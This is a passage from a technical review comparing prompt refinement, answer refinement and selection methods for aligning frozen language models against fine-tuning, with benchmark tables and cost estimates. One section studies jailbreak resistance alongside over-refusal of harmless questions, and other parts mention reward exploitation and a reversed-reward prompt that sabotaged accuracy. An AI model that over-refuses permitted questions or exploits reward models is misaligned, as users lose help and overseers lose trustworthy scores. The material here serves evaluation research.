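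The ablations suggest that most of the improvement came from the examples. When Singla and colleagues replaced the optimised system prompt with a basic one but kept the examples, the average score fell by only 0.02 for both Mistral models, 0.06 for Llama 2 70B and 0.13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they kept the optimised prompt and removed the examples, it fell by 0.39 for the fine-tuned Mistral model, 0.60 for Llama 2 and 0.21 for GPT-3.5. The fine-tuned Mistral model scored 3.67 with the optimised prompt alone, almost the same as with the basic one. So the longer search over some 120 prompts added little for that model, and the five simple revisions of each example mattered more.

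The other parts of DRPO were tested only on the fine-tuned Mistral model. Choosing criteria for each query, instead of always using the same six, raised the average score from 3.86 to 4.06, and nearly all of this gain came from the examples. Beam search scored 4.06, while keeping one prompt at a time and random sampling both scored 4.02, a difference small enough to be noise. Part of DRPO's lead over URIAL may also come from retrieving examples that resemble the question, which URIAL doesn't do.

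The final system prompts differ between models. The one for GPT-3.5 Turbo includes instructions to avoid technical jargon, use stories and analogies, and admit uncertainty about historical "what-ifs". The one for Mistral 7B discourages needless repetition and a robotic tone. Singla and colleagues present such differences as evidence that DRPO finds each model's weaknesses, and repetition is a common fault of small models. But both prompts also state that the model can't access real-time data or take physical actions, and those statements came from the instructions to GPT-4, which asked for a prompt that mentions these limitations, rather than from the search.

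### Refining one answer while the user waits

Standing instructions can't anticipate what will be wrong with a particular answer. Test-Time Preference Optimization (TPO), from Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, runs the loop on the answer itself. It combines best-of-N sampling with written criticism:

1. The frozen model writes N answers, five by default, and a reward model scores them.
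2. The software shows the model the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and the model explains the strengths and weaknesses of each.
3. The model turns this critique into suggestions for improving the better answer.
4. It writes N new answers that follow the suggestions, and the reward model scores these too.
5. The software picks the best and worst of all the answers so far and returns to step 2.

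After D rounds, the software has scored N·(D + 1) answers, and it returns the highest-scoring one from any round. Li, Hu and colleagues call the critique a "textual loss" and the suggestions a "textual gradient", by analogy with training, but the loop doesn't compute gradients or change weights.

One example asks for the best universities for robotics. The top answer scored −0.3 and the bottom one −6.5. In its critique, the model wrote that the top answer listed five universities and the bottom answer only one. Its suggestions included adding job placement rates and industry partnerships. A reward model outputs only a number, and this step turns that number into written feedback the frozen model can use. The model has to guess the reason for the scores, since it is never told why one answer scored higher.

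Li, Hu and colleagues tracked the average reward over five rounds. The first round brought the largest improvement and later ones had less effect, so they used two rounds in their main tests. The following results are for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had learned from example answers but not from preferences:

| Setting | Answers examined | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
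|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 1 | 16.8 | 27.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| Two rounds of 5 | 15 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Five rounds of 20 | 120 | 55.7 | 37.8 | 77.5 | 71.8 |

On AlpacaEval, two rounds raised the ordinary win rate by 23.7 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 5.2. Correcting for length therefore removes more than three-quarters of the apparent gain, as one would expect when so many of the loop's suggestions are to add detail. The improvement in mathematics is harder to explain by length, because lengthening a wrong answer doesn't make it correct. Some of that improvement may come from selection alone, though, since the reward model chose among 15 answers and the table has no best-of-15 result for comparison.

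The largest setting used eight times as many answers as the default. It gained another 4.8 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval but only 0.6 in mathematics. It had both more rounds and more answers per round, so the table can't show which change helped.

Another experiment separates the two better. Two rounds of 15 answers, three rounds of 10 and four rounds of 5 all reached about the same reward. Counting the initial drafts, these settings examine 45, 40 and 25 answers, so the settings with more rounds needed fewer answers. On randomly chosen prompts, GPT-4 preferred TPO's choice from 15 answers to the best of 30 in 65.2% of cases, and to the best of 60 in 57.5%. But Li, Hu and colleagues do not report a correction for length here, and given the AlpacaEval results, such a correction could change these percentages considerably.

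On two test sets, they measured quality with the same reward model that guided most of the runs. This would normally be weak evidence, but they also ran TPO with a different reward model as the guide. On the helpful-harmless data, the first model's average score rose from −4.1 to 0.1 with the other guide, and to −0.6 when the first model was itself the guide. So the loop was not merely exploiting one reward model's peculiarities, although both models may favor long answers.

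Nothing in the loop checks facts. In an example about animation software, the model suggested adding prices, and the revised answer quoted monthly fees for several products, which the frozen model could only supply from memory. In another, about finding water in the desert, the model suggested citing sources, but the revised answer added examples from Petra, the Negev and the Atacama without citing any. A reward model may score such details highly even if they are false.

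### GEPA: learning from failures

The feedback in DRPO and TPO is another model's evaluation. Many tasks provide firmer feedback, such as a compiler's error message or a list of the requirements that an answer failed to meet. *GEPA* (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of feedback to improve standing instructions. It keeps a growing pool of prompts and produces new ones from old ones, often for systems that use several prompts together.

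In each round, GEPA picks a prompt from its pool and uses it to run the system on a small batch of training tasks. It records the model's reasoning, the score for each task and any written feedback. A language model reads these records, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a larger validation set. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on that set.

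A search that always revises the prompt with the best average score can get stuck, so GEPA keeps every prompt that achieves the top score on at least one validation task. It drops a prompt only if another does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. It then picks a remaining prompt at random to revise, and each prompt's chance is proportional to the number of tasks on which it has the top score. If three prompts lead on six, three and one of ten tasks, their chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. Later prompts can therefore still include a useful trick from a prompt with a poor average.

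One of the systems answers questions that require facts from several documents. The original prompt for its second search told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version is many paragraphs long. It tells the model to look for what the first search missed, and gives an example in which the summary covers a small parish but the question is about the whole region.

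Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B on each task with 24,000 rollouts (scored attempts at the task), while GEPA used about 3,900 on average.

| Test | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
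| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| PUPA (delegation that protects privacy) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

GEPA outperformed GRPO on five of the six tests and scored 5.9 points higher on average across all six. Its advantage was largest on the two tasks that involve searching documents, where a written procedure can specify what to look for. GRPO, which changes the model's weights, did better on AIME, where the difficulty lies in the reasoning. These GRPO runs trained only adapters, but full fine-tuning gave a similar result.

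These tests measure success at tasks, not whether people prefer the answers, so GEPA is only indirect evidence about alignment. It shows that reflection can improve a prompt efficiently when the feedback is informative. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that written explanations from human graders could serve as feedback, which would bring the method much closer to preference alignment, but their six tests don't measure how well this would work.

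The loop also works just as well with a bad objective. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the reward, GEPA produced a prompt that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%. The prompt kept the task description and only added irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils. Most of the model's responses then ended with a literal placeholder instead of an answer.

### When do more rounds help?

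More rounds can't help much if the search keeps revising the same idea. With Qwen3 8B on four of the tasks above, GEPA gained 12.4 points over the original prompt, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt and 5.1 for beam search, the method DRPO uses for system prompts. On IFBench, always revising the best prompt lowered the score on new questions from 36.9 to 30.4. Refinement can add rules that suit the training tasks but do harm elsewhere, so a developer needs to check the final prompt on questions that weren't used to refine it.

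The frozen model also has to be able to follow the criticism. When Li, Hu and colleagues ran TPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average reward of its answers fell from round to round. TPO returns the best-scoring answer from any round, so the later rounds wasted computation but could not lower the final answer's score. The DRPO paper likewise predicts smaller gains for weak models, which may not cope with long and complicated instructions.

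It is less clear whether a model can improve its answers by criticising them without outside feedback. DRPO's title includes the term "self-alignment", but GPT-4 Turbo supplied the criticism for every model in the table. Li, Hu and colleagues tested a simpler loop in which the model criticised its best answer without seeing a worse one. This improved the model that had no preference training, though less than TPO did from the second round on. It added little for models that already had such training. The reward model still chose which answer to revise, so even this loop relied on some outside feedback.

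Lu and colleagues' results on self-judgement give some reason for pessimism, because a model that can't identify the better of its own answers can't reliably detect whether a revision improved one. Self-critique could still help with obvious faults, such as a missing greeting or an ignored word limit.

A finding from 2025 raises the question of whether the criticism matters at all. Ma, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Alignment of LLM with Inference-Free Self-Refinement*, report that a fixed instruction to refine can lead a model to produce preferred answers with no specific feedback, and even with no first draft to refine. If so, part of what looks like learning from criticism may be the effect of simply asking for a better answer. (The improvement of more than 10% that Ma and colleagues report comes from using this effect in preference training, which changes the weights,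 so it doesn't measure what the instruction does for a frozen model.)

TPO's published examples fit this explanation fairly well. The suggestions for the desert question were to add examples, discuss limitations, offer extra tips and cite sources, which would suit almost any informative answer. A better test would compare TPO with a single fixed instruction containing those four suggestions, using the same reward model and the same number of answers. If the two did equally well, developers could put the instruction in the system prompt and skip the loop. TPO's own baselines do not test this, since each involves either criticism of a particular answer or no revision.

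The models in the DRPO and TPO experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Current models tend to give structured and detailed answers without being asked, so general advice to do so probably helps them less. Specific external feedback, such as a report of a failed test or an overlooked requirement, should remain useful for longer because even a very capable model may have no other way to get that information.

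### Does a tuned prompt work on another model?

A developer who has spent many rounds on a prompt will want to keep it when the model changes. Pan and colleagues wrote in their 2025 survey that researchers had not studied enough whether prompt methods adapt to different models. The evidence since then is mixed, and most of it concerns tasks with right answers.

DRPO includes a small test of whether a system prompt optimised for one model's preference alignment helps another model. With the optimised examples in place, Mistral 7B scored 4.06 with its own prompt, 4.03 with Llama 2 70B's and 4.04 with a basic one. Llama 2 70B scored 4.23 with its own, 4.19 with Mistral's and 4.17 with the basic one. Singla and colleagues conclude that a transferred prompt can bring significant improvements, but a gain of 0.02 over the basic prompt for Llama and a loss of 0.01 for Mistral hardly show this. The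 examples are a better candidate for reuse, since the same set helped all the models.

Prompts that GEPA tuned on Qwen3 8B also helped GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 for reasoning tasks usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, but less than they helped DeepSeek-V3. In a few cases they did worse than the starting prompt.

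Results from 2026 on reusing tuned prompts with other models are less encouraging. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), researchers tuned a system prompt for each of 11 models and tried every prompt on every other model. The task was to judge whether one statement follows from another. A prompt tuned for another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. *APO-DD* (2026), which deals with separating the threads of a group conversation, reports that some prompts tuned for Qwen3.5-9B did worse on Gemma-4-12B than the starting prompt.

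A prompt that greatly improves one model may not help others. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of the seven other models worse at chess puzzles. The prompt tuned for another model, Jev 1.13, improved all seven.

One plausible explanation is that prompts mix advice about the task, which should transfer to other models, with corrections for a particular model's habits, which may not. GEPA's results are consistent with this. Its HotpotQA prompt, which explains how to search for missing documents, kept about 89% of its benefit when moved from Qwen3 to GPT-4.1 Mini. Its prompt for LiveBench-Math, where there is less procedure to explain, kept about 19%.

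Very short prompts may also be more fragile, since words that are redundant for one model may be necessary for another. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) examines example prompts that software has shortened as far as possible for one model. Most still worked on other models, but one written for Qwen 2.5 32B failed on all five of them. A longer version from the same model, at about 97 tokens, met the task's requirements 93.4% of the time on other models.

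When the model changes, a developer should therefore test the old prompt against a plain one on the new model before deciding whether to keep it. If the old prompt does no better, the developer can restart the loop from the saved examples and the records of past failures.

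## How do the three approaches compare with each other and with fine-tuning?

Most experiments so far compare a method with ordinary generation from the same model. They show that the method has an effect, but not whether a developer should choose it over another method or over fine-tuning. Deciding that requires applying each method, and fine-tuning, to the same starting model and having the same judge assess the answers to the same questions.

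### A test of five methods

Song and colleagues ran such a test to evaluate ICDPO. They applied five methods to three base models with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged the answers to AlpacaEval's 805 questions. The figures are length-controlled win rates:

| Method | Approach | LLaMA | LLaMA-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | external selection | 1.58% | 6.31% | 17.14% |
| Blockwise selection | external selection | 2.29% | 6.20% | 18.51% |
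| URIAL | fixed prompt | 5.38% | 6.95% | 21.90% |
| RAIN | self-selection | 6.81% | 16.27% | 26.32% |
| ICDPO | examples and self-selection | 10.00% | 18.66% | 26.53% |

Self-selection seems to work best, followed by prompting and then external selection. But the test was unfair to external selection, because Song and colleagues scored each answer by the probability that LLaMA-2-chat 7B assigned to it, rather than with a reward model trained on human comparisons. They had a better scorer available, since in their own comparison an ordinary reward model usually matched GPT-4's rankings more closely than LLaMA-2-chat did.

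Best-of-N also had worse drafts to choose from. The base model wrote them with no examples in its prompt, whereas ICDPO chose among drafts written with examples. The examples seem to matter a lot. On the helpful-harmless data, LLaMA-2's total was −30.72 with ordinary generation and −22.82 with best-of-N, but 56.97 when the software picked at random among drafts written with examples. Even a much better scorer might not have closed that gap. Researchers would have to give both judges the same drafts to find out which is better.

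Song and colleagues also helped RAIN by giving it examples, which the original method doesn't use. For AlpacaEval, they took these from the benchmark's own human annotations, so the examples probably resemble the test questions more than URIAL's three fixed ones do. Song and colleagues also left BPO, their own example of prompt refinement, out of the test.

ICDPO leads RAIN by only 0.21 points on Mistral. With 805 questions, chance could move a win rate of 26% by about three points either way, so the two methods are tied on that model. ICDPO's lead is larger on the two weaker models, but its inventors ran the test, and researchers usually know how to make their own method perform well.

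The order changed slightly on a second test, Arena-Hard, where Mistral scored 5.9 with RAIN, 6.0 with URIAL and 7.8 with ICDPO. The paper reports that ICDPO led the next best method by 2.8 points, but the difference between these scores is 1.8. The reference answers came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a fine-tuned model of about the same size, and a model that matched it would score 50. By this measure, no method brought the base model close to the fine-tuned one, although Llama 3 is also newer than Mistral 7B.

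### When the researchers trained the competitor

The result of any comparison with fine-tuning depends on how good the fine-tuning was. In several studies, the researchers who proposed a method for frozen models also trained the fine-tuned models they compared it with.

Li and colleagues compared RAIN with two versions of LLaMA 30B, one fine-tuned with RLHF and the other with RLAIF, in which a model replaces the human annotators. With GPT-4 as the judge, they describe RAIN's harmlessness on the helpful-harmless data as "comparable, if not superior". But the comparison covers only harmlessness, on which RAIN had already reached 97%, so it cannot show whether RLHF made the model more helpful. Li and colleagues give the learning rates but not the amount of training data, so it is hard to tell how strong the fine-tuned versions were.

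Mudgal and colleagues' comparison is more informative because every method optimized the same reward. They fine-tuned a small PaLM 2 model with PPO, DPO and IPO (a method related to DPO, with extra protection against over-fitting). For DPO and IPO, the model generated new pairs of answers throughout training, and the researchers used the reward to choose the better answer in each pair. They trained for half a pass through the data when the reward was length, and for one pass when it was helpfulness and harmlessness. They repeated the training with different penalties to compare the methods at the same KL divergence from the original model.

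When the reward was length, Controlled Decoding gained more reward than all three fine-tuning methods at a given divergence, even when it adjusted only one token at a time. For helpfulness and harmlessness, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge, adjusting single tokens brought little advantage, but blockwise selection had much higher win rates than PPO and IPO. Blockwise selection also beat IPO on summaries of Reddit posts.

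Mudgal and colleagues measured divergence in a way that favoured fine-tuning. For blockwise selection, they used an upper bound, which may overstate how far the method moved the model from the original. They also measured divergence over whole answers, which PPO, DPO and IPO control directly and Controlled Decoding does not. Controlled Decoding's advantage is therefore unlikely to come from the measurement. But developers mainly want good answers, and divergence matters only as a warning of over-optimisation or lost abilities. A fine-tuned model that has moved further from the original may still give better answers.

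Blockwise selection also generates several candidates for every block, whereas a fine-tuned model normally writes one answer. To make the comparison fairer, Mudgal and colleagues applied best-of-N to the DPO model with the same number of candidates. When the reward was length, which is unusually easy to predict, blockwise selection on the frozen model still did better with 4, 8 and 16 candidates, and its lead grew with more candidates. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they applied both kinds of selection to the DPO model with four candidates each, and neither did better than the other. Because both used the DPO model, this result doesn't show whether selection on the frozen model would have done as well.

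### A rewriter against PPO and DPO

Cheng and colleagues compared BPO with preference training on two Vicuna models, which were LLaMA models already fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. GPT-4 was the judge, and the table gives the share of comparisons won minus the share lost, averaged over four test sets:

| Comparison | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO against original model | +7.0 | +8.7 |
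| DPO against original model | +20.4 | +18.1 |
| BPO against original model | +18.5 | +13.1 |
| BPO against PPO | +13.8 | +7.9 |
| BPO against DPO | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| BPO with PPO against original model | +15.2 | +17.0 |
| BPO with DPO against original model | +29.1 | +32.9 |

"Black-Box Prompt Optimization: Aligning Large Language Models without Model Training" concludes that BPO outperforms both PPO and DPO. BPO clearly beat PPO, but its lead over DPO is less than one point and depends on how the results are averaged. The paper gives each test set equal weight, although the smallest has 80 prompts and the largest has 252, and BPO did best on the smallest. If every prompt counts equally instead, DPO leads by about 2.5 points on the 7B model and 1 point on the 13B model. None of these differences between BPO and DPO is large enough to show which method is better.

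BPO may also have had an advantage because one test set came from the same four datasets as its training prompts. It may have gained from answer length too, which the comparison did not control for and which in later tests accounted for more than half of BPO's average gain on AlpacaEval. DPO can also make answers longer, so correcting for length might favour either method. A cautious reading is that a rewriter did about as well as DPO on two models from 2023, which is still a good result for a method that can't change the model's weights.

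### Better training data can reverse the result

Song and colleagues compared ICDPO with DPO and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They used LoRA, an adapter method, because their computing resources were limited. The training answers came from LLaMA-2-chat, and a reward model scored the answers to the helpful-harmless prompts. The first version of the paper, from 2024, also includes results with answers from GPT-3.5, which the published comparison leaves out. "Best ICDPO" is the version that retrieves examples similar to the prompt and contrasts good examples with bad ones.

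| Source of answers | Method | LLaMA | LLaMA-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-chat | Supervised fine-tuning | 34.73 | 57.59 | 63.43 |
| LLaMA-2-chat | DPO | 43.02 | 68.34 | 69.26 |
| LLaMA-2-chat | Best ICDPO | 51.56 | 69.66 | 73.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | Supervised fine-tuning | 19.05 | 52.87 | 76.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | DPO | 30.88 | 95.00 | 86.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | Best ICDPO | 42.91 | 63.42 | 65.88 |

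With LLaMA-2-chat's answers, the best version of ICDPO had the highest score on all three models, though its small lead over DPO on LLaMA-2 could be noise. On Mistral, it also beat CPO-SimPO, a more recent training method, by 73.59 to 73.07. With GPT-3.5's answers, DPO was ahead by about 32 points on LLaMA-2 and 21 on Mistral. ICDPO kept its lead only on LLaMA, the weakest of the three models.

DPO used the better GPT-3.5 answers to improve LLaMA-2 and Mistral a great deal, while ICDPO was held back because, as described earlier, these answers are harder for base models to imitate from a prompt. The published comparison therefore used the data that suited ICDPO. However, GPT-3.5's own answers scored only 89.89, so DPO's score of 95.00 may partly reflect the reward model overrating some feature that DPO exaggerated.

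Song and colleagues write that a direct comparison "may not be entirely fair", because ICDPO needs one GPU and only a few examples. This understates how much data its best version uses. Each prompt contains two examples, but the software retrieves them from a large collection, and somebody must first obtain good answers for all of it.

LLaMA-2-chat is a useful point of comparison because Meta made it by fine-tuning the LLaMA-2 base model. Its answers on this dataset scored 83.57, compared with −30.72 for the base model. The best version of ICDPO closed about 88% of that gap, with help from LLaMA-2-chat's answers.

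### When the developer trained the competitor

Companies usually put far more work into fine-tuning the models they release than researchers can put into a baseline. The DRPO experiments compared base models using DRPO's prompts against these company-tuned versions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The base versions of Mistral and Llama 2 scored higher than their fine-tuned versions, but the base version of Llama 3 did so only on depth (3.50 to 3.45) and was well behind on helpfulness (4.02 to 4.43).

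These comparisons give the base model a carefully optimised prompt and the fine-tuned model a one-line prompt. When both versions had DRPO's prompts, the fine-tuned version tied with the base version for Mistral 7B and led by 0.13 points for Llama 2 70B and 0.52 for Llama 3 8B. Mistral's result suggests that prompting can sometimes replace light fine-tuning, but it clearly did not for Llama 3, the newest of the three.

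URIAL's results follow a similar pattern. Lin and colleagues had found that it brought base models to about the level of instruction-tuned ones on their own test. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on MT-Bench with nine pairs of models, including the base version of GPT-4, to which OpenAI gave them access. GPT-4 scored each answer out of ten. The table shows seven of the pairs:

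| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, fine-tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

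URIAL outscored fine-tuning on the first turn for only two of the nine pairs, Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B, both among Lin and colleagues' original models. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the fine-tuned model's first-turn score rose by 1.59 points, while the base model's score with URIAL rose by 0.10. Meta's fine-tuning had improved a great deal between the releases, but URIAL's fixed prompt gained little from the better base model.

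Second-turn scores were much worse. A follow-up question such as "Can you make that letter shorter?" requires the model to use the earlier exchange, but all of URIAL's examples end after one answer. Adding a second turn to each example raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the original examples and adding a separately labelled group of three new two-turn examples instead raised it to 6.71. The fine-tuned version scored 7.73, so the three new examples closed somewhat more than half of the gap.

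URIAL's success also depends partly on how the software picks tokens. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token, after lowering the probability of tokens that had already appeared. With these settings, Zhao and colleagues found that the Mistral v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on the first turn with no prompt, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. A base model often goes wrong when the software draws an improbable token. Fine-tuning seems to make such draws less harmful, since the fine-tuned model did about equally well across all the settings Zhao and colleagues tried.

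### The same examples in the prompt and in training

The comparisons with developers' models don't show whether fine-tuning does better because it changes the weights or because it uses more and better data. Zhao and colleagues separated these explanations by putting examples in a base model's prompt and, for comparison, fine-tuning the model on the same examples. The examples came from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality questions and answers.

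With up to 50 examples, Mistral v0.2 got almost identical first-turn scores whether the examples were put in its prompt or used for fine-tuning. With more, fine-tuning kept improving. Llama 3.1 8B did better with prompting when there were 3 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best score prompting reached with 20 or 30. So a developer with only a few dozen good examples may lose nothing by not fine-tuning, at least for single questions.

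Prompting could not make use of a larger collection of examples. Llama 3.1 8B can fit more than 200 in its prompt, but its first-turn score levelled off at around 30 and fell slightly after 100. By contrast, earlier researchers had found that models keep benefiting from many more examples on tasks such as translation and summarisation.

Choosing examples carefully helped more than adding them at random. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example for URIAL and kept the one that raised the MT-Bench score most. This example raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more brought it to 7.81, still below the 8.27 of Meta's fine-tuned version. Because they chose the examples using the same questions they reported scores on, part of this gain may not carry over to other questions. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate rose from 7.28% to 8.61% with the first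 added example, but fell to 8.19% with all three.

Fine-tuning and prompting also differed on the second turn. None of the SkillMix examples has a follow-up question, yet fine-tuning on them improved the models' answers to follow-ups. Fine-tuned on the full set, Mistral nearly matched its developer's version. Putting the same examples in the prompt made second-turn answers worse than using no examples. Models seem to copy the prompt's single-answer format closely, but to learn something more general from training.

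Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model picks up a style of answering from its prompt but gets too weak a signal to learn much from further examples. This fits their finding that Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.83 with URIAL's three answers without their questions, almost as high as the 6.95 it scored with the complete examples. But the content of the examples still matters. When they used six examples and paired each question with its neighbour's answer, the score dropped to 2.13, far below the 6.25 that the base model scored with no examples.

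The limit on examples may not apply to written procedures. GEPA's instructions beat reinforcement learning on most of its tests with a much newer model, though those tests did not cover conversation.

### Resisting attacks without refusing too much

Fine-tuning's advantage might be smaller for safety, since a change of style is often enough to prevent a harmful answer. Pan and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B chat, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They used 456 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench, 500 attacks from SafeEdit designed to bypass safety training, and 753 harmless questions from TruthfulQA.

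| Method | What it does | Harmful requests resisted | Attacks resisted | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 99.78% | 37.60% | 5.05% |
| SafeDecoding | Fine-tuning for safety | 100.00% | 94.60% | 54.44% |
| URIAL | Adds a fixed prompt | 99.34% | 66.60% | 15.94% |
| SCANS | Edits the model's activations | 99.34% | 97.80% | 0.80% |
| RA-LLM | Drops random parts of the request and checks the response | 100.00% | 98.00% | 36.12% |

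The first set of requests is too easy to show differences between the methods, because the original model already resisted nearly all of them. With URIAL, the model resisted 145 more of the 500 attacks than it did originally, but it also refused 82 more of the 753 harmless questions. SafeDecoding stopped a further 140 attacks but refused more than half of the harmless questions, so a tenant who asked about withholding rent might well get no answer.

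Pan and colleagues conclude that training-free methods can match or exceed fine-tuning. Their best evidence is SCANS, which resisted more attacks than SafeDecoding and refused fewer harmless questions than the original model. But SCANS falls outside the three approaches and needs access that most API customers don't have. Pan and colleagues also followed the SCANS paper in choosing AdvBench and TruthfulQA, which may favour SCANS. They did not test RAIN, best-of-N or BPO.

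SafeDecoding is also a poor representative of fine-tuning in general. It is a specialised defence against attacks, so its 54% refusal rate doesn't mean that RLHF or DPO would have the same effect. The original model had already been through Meta's preference training, and its refusal rate was only 5%.

The refusal rates may not be exact either, because Pan and colleagues' software counted any answer containing certain keywords as a refusal. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so a good answer often has to contradict the question. If the keywords included a word such as "cannot", a correct statement that people cannot see the Great Wall from the Moon would count as a refusal. URIAL's examples could add to these errors because they teach a sympathetic and cautious tone.

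Results from one 2023 model show that a prompt alone can make an already aligned model much harder to attack and also make it refuse more harmless questions. But the sizes of these effects depend on how the model behaved beforehand. URIAL could do little to improve the resistance of a newer model that already withstands 95% of the same attacks, and might still make it refuse more harmless questions. SafeEdit's attacks are fixed, so the methods could also rank differently against attacks designed to defeat each of them.

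### Using both

A developer can combine fine-tuning with steering. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Vicuna 13B beat the original model by 18.1 points with DPO alone, 13.1 with BPO alone and 32.9 with both, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. Combining BPO with PPO gave less consistent results. On the 7B model, the two together beat the original by 15.2 points, less than the 18.5 for BPO alone.

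Controlled Decoding also combined well with DPO. Mudgal and colleagues applied blockwise selection to a DPO model that the prefix scorer had never seen, and the trade-off between win rate and divergence was slightly better than with any other method they tried. The main benefit was needing fewer candidates, as the combination with 8 per block did about as well as selection on the original model with 32. This is expected mathematically, because the divergence that selection can produce grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and DPO had already supplied about half of the total.

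RAIN raised the truthfulness of LLaMA-2-chat 13B by about five points without making its answers vaguer. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 68.5% to 72.8%. For film reviews, RAIN helped fine-tuned models slightly more than the base model, perhaps because they understood the evaluation question better. It raised the share of positive reviews by 20 points for the base model, LLaMA 7B, compared with 22 for Alpaca 7B and 25 for Vicuna 7B.

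Prompting, by contrast, helped the base Mistral model more than the fine-tuned version. DRPO raised the base model's average score by 1.96 points over a basic prompt, but the fine-tuned version's by only 0.40. Fine-tuning already teaches much of what a good prompt teaches a base model, such as answering the question in an orderly and polite way. Selection can add something that fine-tuning doesn't, because even a well-trained model sometimes writes a bad draft, which a judge can catch.

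Steering can also produce the data for fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues used BPO to rewrite the 52,000 instructions in the Alpaca dataset, generated answers to the new versions with an older OpenAI model, and fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on the result. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model beat one trained on the original dataset by 53.8 points. The margin was still 36.5 points with only 1,000 of the rewritten instructions. They did not control for length here either, and rewritten instructions tend to ask for fuller answers, so the model may have learned mainly to write more. Li and colleagues propose a similar use for RAIN, generating training examples with its slow search so that the fine-tuned model can answer users at normal speed.

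## What do these methods cost, and what access do they need?

Fine-tuning is expensive, but it is done once and doesn't raise the cost of answering each query. Methods for frozen models are usually cheaper to set up, but most of them make every query more expensive, for example by generating extra drafts, running a scorer or lengthening the prompt. Which approach is cheaper overall depends mainly on how many queries the model will answer before the developer replaces it.

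### The break-even point

Suppose that fine-tuning costs $10,000, one answer costs $0.002, and best-of-8 on the frozen model gives answers as good as the fine-tuned model's. (All the prices here are invented.) Best-of-8 generates seven extra answers per query, which cost $0.014, so the extra answers cost as much as the training after

10,000 / (7 × 0.002) ≈ 714,000 queries

A service with 100 queries a day would need almost 20 years to reach this point, and its developer will have replaced the model long before then. A service with 10,000 queries a day would reach it in 71 days.

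A scorer also costs money to build and to run. If T is the cost of training the model, B the cost of building the scorer, c the cost of generating an answer and s the cost of scoring one, then the break-even point is

(T − B) / ((N − 1)·c + N·s)

With a ready-made scorer that costs $0.0005 per answer, best-of-8 adds $0.018 to each query, and the break-even point falls to 556,000 queries. If the developer first has to spend $4,000 on human comparisons and scorer training, the break-even point falls further, to 333,000. But if the alternative is RLHF and its $10,000 cost doesn't include the reward model, the developer pays the $4,000 either way, and the break-even point returns to 556,000.

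Changing the prompt adds much less to each query:

| Method | Extra cost per query | Queries until the extra cost reaches $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 with scoring | $0.018 | 556,000 |
| Best-of-8, ignoring the scorer | $0.014 | 714,000 |
| RAIN, at 4.36 times the ordinary cost | $0.0067 | 1.5 million |
| Rewritten prompt that makes answers 50% longer | $0.001 | 10 million |
| Fixed prompt of 1,000 tokens | $0.0005 | 20 million |

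The last row is about the length of URIAL's prompt, and assumes that a model reads 1,000 tokens for $0.0005. A rewriter such as BPO's adds one pass through a small model and a somewhat longer prompt. The table leaves these out because the longer answers may cost more, since generating a token is usually more expensive than reading one.

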